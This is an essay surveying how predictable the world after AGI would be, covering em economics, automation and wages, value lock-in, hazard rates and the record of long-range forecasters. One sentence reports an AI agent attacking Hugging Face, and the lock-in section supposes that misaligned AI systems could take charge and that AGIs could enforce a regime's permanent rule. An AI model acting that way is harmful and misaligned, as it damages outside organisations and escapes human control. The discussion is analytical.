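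Weather prediction has a similar limit. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from local climate records. Those records remain useful because a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when she can't predict what it will do at a particular time. This isn't always possible, because some systems can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how they start, and in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably. If human history is like that, broad predictions about it could fail as well as detailed ones.

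Chaos may limit what a superintelligence could do much less than what it could foresee, because people who can't predict a chaotic system can often control it or avoid it. The AI Impacts wiki contrasts pinball with chess, in which machines have far surpassed people, and with noughts and crosses, in which nobody can improve on what most children learn. But Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps, away from the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically until a rapid vibration forces it to stand upright. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter pointed out that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

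Heninger and Johnson also think chaos might make it much harder to copy a human brain in software. If single proteins amplify tiny disturbances, a model of whole neurons may be too crude. But an emulation would only have to do something the original person might have done, not exactly what she would have done, and this is fairly easy in the simpler kinds of chaos.

### The Age of Em

The fullest attempt to forecast a world after AGI is Hanson's *The Age of Em*, published in 2016. Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan human brains and run them as software, creating minds he calls "ems". Reason's *Billions of Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that this would take cheap, fast computers and scanners, and detailed models of brain cells. Hanson expects ems sometime in the next century or so, before anyone builds AI of human ability in another way. He applies standard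 economics, and some physics, to work out how ems would live.

Robin Hanson's central prediction about ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, is that their wages would fall almost to subsistence. An em is a file, so anyone with the file and a computer can make another worker just as skilled as the first. Suppose an em lawyer earns twenty dollars an hour, and the hardware, power and cooling to run her cost one dollar. Somebody can make money by running a second copy, and then a third. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, until it barely covers the cost of running one more. This happens only if the owners of the files compete and no government or guild limits the number of copies. Human lawyers couldn't live on such a wage, so they would have to live on investments.

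Hanson also predicts very crowded cities. He expects some ems to run a thousand times faster than people, so a thousandth of a second would feel to them like a second. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so two of these ems living 150 kilometres apart would feel they waited at least a second for each reply. Ems who work together would therefore want to live close together. Their computers would give off a lot of heat in a small space, so *The Age of Em* describes the cities as hot as well as dense.

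Hanson also thinks that the em economy might double every month. Today, a country can build factories much faster than it can raise and train workers, so extra factories soon have nobody to run them. Ems run on computers, so a factory that makes computers also makes more workers possible, and the whole economy can grow as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates the speed from earlier eras. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first change and about 67 times faster at the second. A third jump in that range would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months. His explanation of why growth would speed up is much better than his estimate of how much, because the estimate relies on only two earlier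 jumps.

At that speed, a person with a thousand dollars invested in the economy as a whole would have about four million a year later. This is why Hanson thinks people could live comfortably without wages. But someone with no savings would have nothing to double, and everyone else would depend on the ems to respect their property.

### How errors multiply

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without those assumptions. Alexander agreed that these numbers weren't overconfident, but thought the book still contained a kind of implicit overconfidence. "Usefully inform" is also a generous standard, since an analysis can be useful even if it is wrong.

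Long chains of reasoning quickly become unreliable. If a prediction depends on five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, the prediction has a 33 per cent chance of being right. With ten steps, the chance falls to 11 per cent. If each of the ten steps is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance is 35 per cent.

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, made a similar calculation for the singularity itself. He divided it into three steps: people build human-level AI within a hundred years, the AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person might give each of the first two steps a 10 to 90 per cent chance, and the third a 20 to 90 per cent chance. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2 per cent and multiplying the highest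 gives 73 per cent, so disagreements about each step can compound into a much larger disagreement about the result.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also understate a forecast's chance of coming true, because the predicted outcome may happen for some other reason. Suppose the five-step argument for very low wages has a 33 per cent chance of being right and, if it fails, another kind of AI has a 30 per cent chance of producing the same result. The total chance of very low wages is then 53 per cent. People also tend to arrive at too low a figure when they forget that success at one step makes the next more likely.

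The economist Bryan Caplan made the most damaging criticism of the book. In Econlib (2016), he accepted Hanson's technological premise but complained that the reasoning from it wasn't rigorous. In a second Econlib post (2016), he argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that this can't be derived from any standard theory. Caplan thought that buyers would choose the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, in which case "at least 90%" of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson maintained that most of his predictions would survive, and challenged Caplan to test them on random pages. According to Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, the first page that came up was 189, where Hanson predicts faster growth partly because em firms would compete harder and replace inefficient arrangements sooner.

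Caplan and Hanson are probably each right about different predictions, because the book's predictions don't all depend on one another. Hanson's chapters on love and religion depend on the ems being much like ordinary people, and if Caplan is right about who gets copied, those chapters are worthless. The argument about wages hardly depends on this, because a slave-owner would also keep making copies until the last one earned only its running costs. Caplan's other complaint, that the book says too little about biological humans, is harder to answer. He estimated in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that only about 2 per cent of it concerned their lives, which are what most readers would want to know about.

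Hanson's starting assumption has held up worst. The blog Bayesian Investor counted among his most doubtful assumptions the idea that ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI of human ability from scratch. By 2026, companies were selling general-purpose AI systems trained on data, and nobody had emulated a human brain. The details of em life now look unlikely to come true, but a company can copy a trained AI system at least as easily as Hanson imagined copying an em.

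### Growth and wages without ems

Economists have since reached Hanson's conclusion about wages in a different way. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages then approach the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. If an hour of bookkeeping takes computing power that rents for two dollars, nobody will pay a bookkeeper three dollars for it unless they want a human to do it. People may keep some jobs in this model, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

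Models of this kind largely agree that if machines can do every task, including making more machines, a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth, and most income goes to whoever owns the machines. If some tasks still need people, the results differ depending on how easily the economy can do without those tasks.

Suppose making a car takes a hundred tasks, each requiring an hour of human work, and machines take over ninety of them at almost no cost. A car now takes ten hours of work, so the same workforce can make ten times as many, and each worker can earn about ten times as much in cars. Improving the machines further adds nothing, because the ten remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, still take ten hours. But if customers will buy a car made without those ten tasks, output can keep growing.

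In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that weak links are common, as they appear to have been in the past. Growth accelerates in their model, but the acceleration raises output by only about 4 per cent in 2040 and about 19 per cent in 2060. In GATE, a model published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025, investment in computing power automates more and more tasks until machines can do them all. Its standard settings produce growth far faster than any in the industrial era.

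The definition of AGI doesn't settle which assumption is better. AGI could do nearly all cognitive work, which would remove many of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti found in the historical record. But it can't lay bricks without a good robot, and some patients will always want a human nurse. So even a forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 can't predict growth in 2045 precisely without knowing about robots and what work people will insist on having other people do.

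Wages can also rise for a long time and then collapse as the economy approaches full automation, as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In the car factory, workers get richer as machines take over the first ninety tasks, but when machines take over the last ten, the wage falls to the cost of running a machine. Someone who extrapolated from the good years would wrongly predict that wages would keep rising. Economists could have warned her that a collapse was possible, but not when to expect it.

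### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a break at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades while people remained in control. They treat inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to use that product as separate steps. A laboratory may improve a diagnostic system in a week, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, so their forecast resembles More's, but with slower change.

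Narayanan and Kapoor still regard the future as uncertain, and they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit many kinds of harm without having to predict which will occur. For example, a government might strengthen the defences of its computer networks and require companies to report accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a society that depends on a few systems is more fragile.

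The AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that people, including doctors and lawyers, had already taken up AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, many without waiting for their institutions to approve. The group also expects the most important use of AI to be inside AI companies, which can use it for their own research without persuading a hospital or a regulator. If this speeds up research enough, they could build a superintelligence before most other organisations have chosen an AI product.

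This reply seems right about adoption, although AI research has its own delays because large experiments take time and a lot of computing power. Slow adoption also doesn't protect organisations from AI systems they never chose to use, such as the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. That incident is also a good argument for resilience, whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change.

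In November 2025, members of the two camps together published a list of points they agreed on. One was that if somebody developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a system soon, so their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is mostly about whether one is near. If one is, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity gives little guidance about the years after it arrives.

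## The view that AGI could make the far future easier to predict

Vinge expected greater intelligence to make the future harder to foresee. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could eventually make it easier to foresee. Human affairs change unpredictably over the centuries partly because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them and their soldiers change sides. AGI could remove these causes of change, and whoever controlled it could then keep the same values in power for millions of years. This would be a case of lock-in, in which some feature of the world persists for a very long time. Lock-in would explain how a superintelligence's values could last, as Bostrom's track hypothesis assumed they would.

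Some people think the far future is already more or less settled, because humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, because evolution will turn our descendants into whatever reproduces fastest, or because moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. Others think nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years. Finnveden and his co-authors think the outcome is open now but could become settled fairly soon after AGI. They argue that this is possible, and say much less about how likely it is.

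### How values could outlast people

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how lock-in might work. Suppose a world government wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of the army and the police, and stores copies of it in many places. The government can also start up an original copy to check that the AGIs now in charge still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

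The government first has to preserve its values exactly. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. A stored mind could answer questions that nobody had foreseen, and computers can protect it from copying errors. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year. If the government keeps eleven copies and repairs them each year by majority vote, it loses the digit only when at least six go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about one in two billion, and each further pair of copies makes it more than twenty times smaller. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the government has to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

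An exact copy of a mind can still change its values because of something it learns, and an AGI that governs has to keep learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for an important decision, the government could start several original copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, it would know something was wrong. A government that feared change enough could forbid the argument that was changing its values, or stop all philosophy and technical progress. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate this kind of drift in practice, but they admit they can't rule out every source of it.

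The plan also requires engineers to give an AGI the intended goal, which they can't yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of this alignment problem. The AGI wouldn't have to be smarter than people, and a government without rivals could run very slow and expensive checks. If nobody solves even the easy version, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, so ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue in that case either.

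AGI could also remove the need for succession. Caplan has argued that the replacement of dead leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. However, an analysis by Sandberg, also cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Immortality would therefore do little to extend the rule of someone who could still lose a war or be overthrown in a coup.

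Loyal machines would help more against coups, which succeed when soldiers join in or refuse to stop them. A government with an army of loyal AGIs could even let its citizens read and say what they liked, because it wouldn't matter if somebody persuaded them that the government was evil. MacAskill adds that rulers may be able to design most of the new minds in their society to approve of the regime.

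These methods mainly protect a regime from change that starts inside it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because it lost a war, and a visit by American warships in 1853 led Japan to take up guns again after it had almost abandoned them. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could use AGIs to watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from forming. The paper gives hacking as a less certain case, since one attack might do far more damage in a world with a single government. It also makes an exception for alien civilisations, but puts the first expected encounter billions of years away.

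Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called it one of the weakest parts of his case, partly because no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written one, but their argument is no stronger than its assumption that some person or group will become dominant.

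### If nobody wins

MacAskill thinks lock-in might not require a single winner. Two countries could build AGIs to enforce a treaty, provided each could check what the other's machines would do. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way round them, but MacAskill suggests that defenders could have a permanent advantage in wars between star systems once nothing important was left to invent. The argument about defence is much more speculative than the one about a world government, because it depends on weapons that nobody has designed.

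Hanson's review of MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, titled *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), complained that MacAskill's idea of lock-in mixes up different things. Values might stop changing because a ruler prevents it, or because long competition has left only the values that spread best. In the second case, a forecaster could ask which values help their holders multiply, without needing to know who won any particular struggle. Continued competition would make lock-in by a ruler less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily make the far future unpredictable.

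Competition might also stop favouring any particular values. Today, people's values can affect how well they compete. For example, a general who hates war may fight badly. If AGIs can fight and trade equally well whatever their final goals, groups with different values could compete for a very long time without any of those values becoming more common.

### The arithmetic of persistence

How long an institution lasts depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it falls, given that it hasn't fallen yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the institution survives for *t* years with probability

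e^(−*ht*).

If something has a constant hazard rate of *h* a year, its half-life, the time it has an even chance of surviving, is about 0.69/*h* years. At 1 per cent a year, the half-life is 69 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 22,000. At 0.01 per cent, the half-life is about 6,900 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand is 90 per cent. The hazard rate must be no more than about one in 1.4 million a year to give an even chance of lasting a million years.

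Natural disasters might be rare enough to allow this. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation this century, or about one in a million a year. If this were the only risk, the half-life would be nearly 700,000 years. Machines should survive better than humans, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. Hacking, design mistakes and revolt seem more dangerous, and nobody has good figures for those risks.

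People living under the institution couldn't find out its hazard rate just by waiting. If it survived its first century, they could rule out only rates above about 3 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. To predict that it would last a million years, they would have to understand why it was stable.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same formula to test whether people can do more good by trying to influence the far future than by helping people now. He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on public health yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years by a tiny amount, *p*. The benefit lasts until some event makes the spending irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it had saved, or another species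 could have built a civilisation anyway if humanity had died out. The yearly rate of such events is *r*.

If people stay on Earth and civilisation is worth *v* healthy years per year, the expected benefit is the integral of *pv*e^(−*rt*) over time, which is roughly *pv*/*r*. Tarsney chooses cautious values of 2 in 100 trillion for *p* and six billion for *v*. This makes *pv* 0.00012, so the gift does more good than public health only if *r* is below about one in 83 million per year.

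If people instead settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, *r* only has to be below 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that lasts longer also becomes much bigger. At *r* = 0.0001, the gift does about 3 times as much good as public health, and at *r* = 0.00001 it does about 33,000 times as much. Tarsney thinks *r* could be anything from just under 1 per cent a year to practically zero. The gift does so much good at low values of *r* that a one-in-a-million chance that people settle space with *r* at most one in a million is enough to make it about 47 times as good as public health on average. Tarsney is uneasy about a conclusion that rests on such small probabilities.

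His example is about extinction, and he suspects that *r* is higher for efforts to change values or institutions, because people can later undo those changes, or might have made them later anyway. Lock-in would lower *r* for values too. But *r* measures how long someone's influence lasts, which can differ from how predictable the world is. If every country was going to become a democracy by the year 3000 and remain one, a forecaster could predict that every country would be a democracy in the year 5000, but founding a democracy today would make no difference to that outcome.

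### Whether the hazard stays constant

MacAskill thinks a regime could lower its own hazard rate. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty years to secure itself for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, it will eventually fall, even if each period is twice as long as the last. It has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten periods, which last 10,230 years in all, and this is far better than it would do at a constant yearly risk. If it also halves the risk each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, it has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. So permanent lock-in requires a government to keep removing dangers faster than it meets new ones. Tarsney gives a reason to doubt that this is easy, which is that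 most of the catastrophes that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago.

Tarsney points out that uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect even if the true rate never changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks an institution's annual rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. At the average rate of about 0.5 per cent, the institution would have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. But given what she knows, its chance is 45 per cent, because it will probably last that long if the lower rate is correct. A forecaster who thinks lock-in is merely possible should therefore give it a good deal of weight when she predicts the distant future.

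History gives little support for such low rates. In his earlier book, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. A critic on the blog Crooked Timber, in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), called it contentious to claim that history is easy to change at first and becomes rigid later. MacAskill has since answered that past change doesn't guarantee future change, and that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles into a slot. But the ball stops because of friction, so the comparison helps his case only if loyal machines, long lives and the end of rivalry would slow history down in the same way.

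### Predictable only afterwards

Suppose that twenty groups with different values are equally likely to gain control of the world, and that the winner has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control for a million years. Before the winner emerges, a forecaster has about a 5 per cent chance of correctly naming the group that will be in control a million years from now. Once the winner emerges, her chance rises to about 90 per cent, even if she has learned nothing else.

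Lock-in would therefore concentrate uncertainty about the far future in the years around the transition, which could be exceptionally hard to predict. MacAskill expects that in an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. If so, an event as small as a delayed shipment of chips might determine which values last. The 2040s might be harder to predict from 2026 than the year 100,000 would be from 2100.

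MacAskill expects much less than complete lock-in by 2100. He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third. The figure is a personal judgement, and in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an online summary of his paper, he says he is not very confident that the events he describes will happen.

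Even a permanent institution may leave much of the future hard to predict. If a government locked in the rule that citizens choose their laws by voting, a forecaster could be nearly certain that elections would still be held in a million years, but have no idea what the laws would be. She would face the same difficulty with a government permanently committed to moral reflection, unless she could work out where the reflection would lead.

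Finnveden and colleagues accept that all institutions that reflect seriously might reach similar conclusions. If they did, who won would matter less, because only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values. But if the conclusions depend on which arguments people happen to hear first, the far future will be harder to predict under an open-minded ruler than under a dogmatic one.

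## How well long-range forecasts of human affairs have done

When Szabo compared AGI to the stock market, he assumed that people have never been able to predict human affairs, and Popper thought he had proved something similar about history. Neither of them measured how accurate forecasts were. Others have, and they found that accuracy varies enormously with the question. Forecasters do badly at predicting how a particular child will be doing in six years, but they have done quite well at predicting which countries would test a nuclear weapon within twenty-five years.

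### Children at nine and fifteen

The best test of forecasts about individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Social scientists had followed 4,242 families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the children were nine, interviews with parents, teachers and children, tests of the children and home visits had produced 12,942 variables for each family. In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six facts about each family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had faced eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job.

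The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families to train their models on, and kept the rest for scoring. This made the task easier than real forecasting, where none of the outcomes are known in advance.

The organisers scored predictions by R², on which guessing the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the average squared error is a fifth smaller than if one always guessed the average, which makes the typical error about 11 per cent smaller. At 0.05, the typical error is less than 3 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and how the family had been doing on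 the same or a similar measure when the child was nine. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have predicted much better from the same data.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the models did so badly. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted.

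A girl called Bella had a happy childhood with two employed parents. After the last survey, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the one term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

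Other errors came from what the surveys had missed. At nine, a girl called Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer on the form, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Still, the interviewers didn't find a handful of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from the spread of outcomes among children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those children. Collecting more variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of cases. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have to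 estimate 500,500 quantities from about 2,100 children.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to statements about how predictable people's lives are, because an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of data may be easy to predict from another. They cite newer work that has begun to predict some outcomes much better from administrative records and children's essays. They argue that we could call an outcome unpredictable only after removing every error due to poor data or poor models, and that we can never know we have done so. They are right, so a low score on one task can't show that people's lives are unpredictable in principle. But Lundberg and colleagues use "irreducible" only relative to a given set of data, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. It also makes little difference to a forecaster today, because a survey of nine-year-olds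 can't include details like Charles's basement.

None of this unpredictability depends on the growth of knowledge, which was the reason Popper gave. Bella's grades fell because of the kind of accident MacIntyre had in mind. Coarse predictions may still work. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when the people in a group vary widely.

### The next choice in an experiment

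Individuals are easier to predict a few seconds ahead. In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in the journal *Nature*. They trained a Meta language model further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments were games in which people gamble for points or learn by trial and error which option gives the best reward.

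Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. In all but one of the experiments for which psychologists had already built a specialised model, Centaur predicted choices better than that model. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64 per cent for the choice a person actually made, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a game or gave the players a third option. Critics doubt that Centaur works at all like a human mind, but a model does not need to work like one to predict people's choices well.

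Centaur had an easier task than the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge. It was given what the person had just done in the same game, there were only a few options, and no major life events came between one choice and the next. Lundberg and colleagues had already suggested that predictions about people would be more accurate over very short periods, or when someone's past result is a good guide to the next one. Centaur's success therefore gives no reason to expect that a similar model could predict what the same people will be doing in ten years.

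### Bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts, who mostly gave odds on events one to five years ahead. They had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields, and also simple rules that assumed past rates would continue. Their accuracy fell as the range grew, and the book had no data on forecasts of more than five years. Tetlock did not find that experts were no better than chance, though the Long Now Foundation repeats the popular version of his result, that the pundits we listen to are no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". He has since complained that reviewers exaggerated his findings.

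Tetlock had, however, asked a few people to look further ahead, and the last of their twenty-five-year forecasts ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group had also estimated the chance of each of forty possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

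On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score can be a single squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Lower is still better. The table compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the same probability of change, equal to the proportion of cases in which change occurred.

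| Question and range | Always "no change" | Always the true proportion | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

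The second rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1997 knew how many of these changes would happen over the next twenty-five years. The forecasters still beat it, except on nuclear weapons over five years, when almost nothing happened. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Szabo's claim, because it shows that some questions about politics have a prediction horizon of at least twenty-five years.

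Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the other forecasters. In their twenty-five-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The non-specialists gave 52 and 13 per cent. The specialists were better at telling the countries apart, and hardly any of their advantage came from calibration, which was good in both groups. Calibration alone doesn't help anyone decide which country to watch, because a forecaster who gave every country a 12 per cent chance, the true proportion over twenty-five years, would also have been perfectly calibrated.

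Specialists in borders and secession did no better than the others. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is probably because building a bomb takes engineering that follows well-understood principles, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a region will break away.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance, in a fairly calm period. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so the specialists' success is based on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond twenty-five years. After a little over fifty years, the extrapolated border forecasts are no more accurate than always saying 50 per cent, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts remain more accurate than that for a century. The extrapolations are based on only three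 forecast ranges, and always saying 50 per cent is a very poor rule for events this rare.

In 1997 the forecasters had also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The specialists said 5 per cent on average and the others 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the others would have done better on their nuclear-war forecasts, scoring 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). Forecasters who think upheaval unlikely score well in a calm period, whether or not it really was unlikely. Someone may therefore have an excellent record up to 2026 partly because nothing like AGI had arrived by then.

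Better forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead. In short-range tournaments, according to research that Tetlock and colleagues cite, training improves accuracy by about 8 to 12 per cent, and selecting the best forecasters improves it by 25 to 40 per cent. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about a tournament that an American intelligence agency ran, reports that accuracy correlated with intelligence but also with other factors, including political knowledge, open-mindedness, working in a team, and time spent revising forecasts. Averaging people's forecasts also helps, and in the study of nuclear weapons and borders it helped most with forecasts twenty-five years ahead. But all these forecasters were human, so the results don't tell us how far ahead a superintelligence could predict.

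### A hundred inventions by 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which became the best-known book of its day on forecasting the future. It lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. The list includes two-way pocket phones and home computers, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

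In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of the list by a panel of experts, who judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, but no other field reached half. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker that has studied old forecasts to see how far it can trust new ones, thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that repeating the work would add little.

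If "very likely" means about 80 per cent, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated on computers and badly overconfident about everything else. Albright argued that the computing forecasts did better because they relied on trends that continued, such as the falling cost of storing and processing data. Kahn and Wiener had no similar trend to support their forecast of artificial moons.

Most old forecasts are harder to score than these. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples from a large collection. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The real figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was roughly 3 per cent too high. The forecaster didn't give a margin of error, so it is unclear whether that counts as a hit. It is also impossible to check the calibration of forecasters who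 never gave probabilities.

These difficulties explain much of a dispute over how good futurists have been. Karnofsky, whose case for "the most important century" relied on lock-in, concluded that their record looked fine. Much of his evidence came from predictions by three science-fiction writers, often for fifty years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of theirs right, and Robert Heinlein about a third. The programmer Dan Luu disagreed. He took futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, to avoid choosing them himself, and scored predictions that were old enough to check. He found the record "overall quite bad", in the words of the online summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He thought this counted against people who now make long-range predictions in order to improve the distant future.

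The two sides disagree partly about how to score forecasts. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would have phones with screens, on which they could see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. One scorer may call this an excellent prediction for its time, while another may count it as one correct sentence in a list full of wrong ones. The percentage of predictions that came true is of little use without some measure of their difficulty, because a futurist could score 100 per cent by predicting only the obvious.

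Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who marks the predictions and how far ahead they were made. He claims that 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 were right. Volunteers from the forum LessWrong judged only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019, made in 1999, to be true or weakly true. The 2019 predictions were made twice as far ahead, so they were probably harder to get right, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, notes that Karnofsky relied on two earlier analyses when he judged Kurzweil's record to be somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre".

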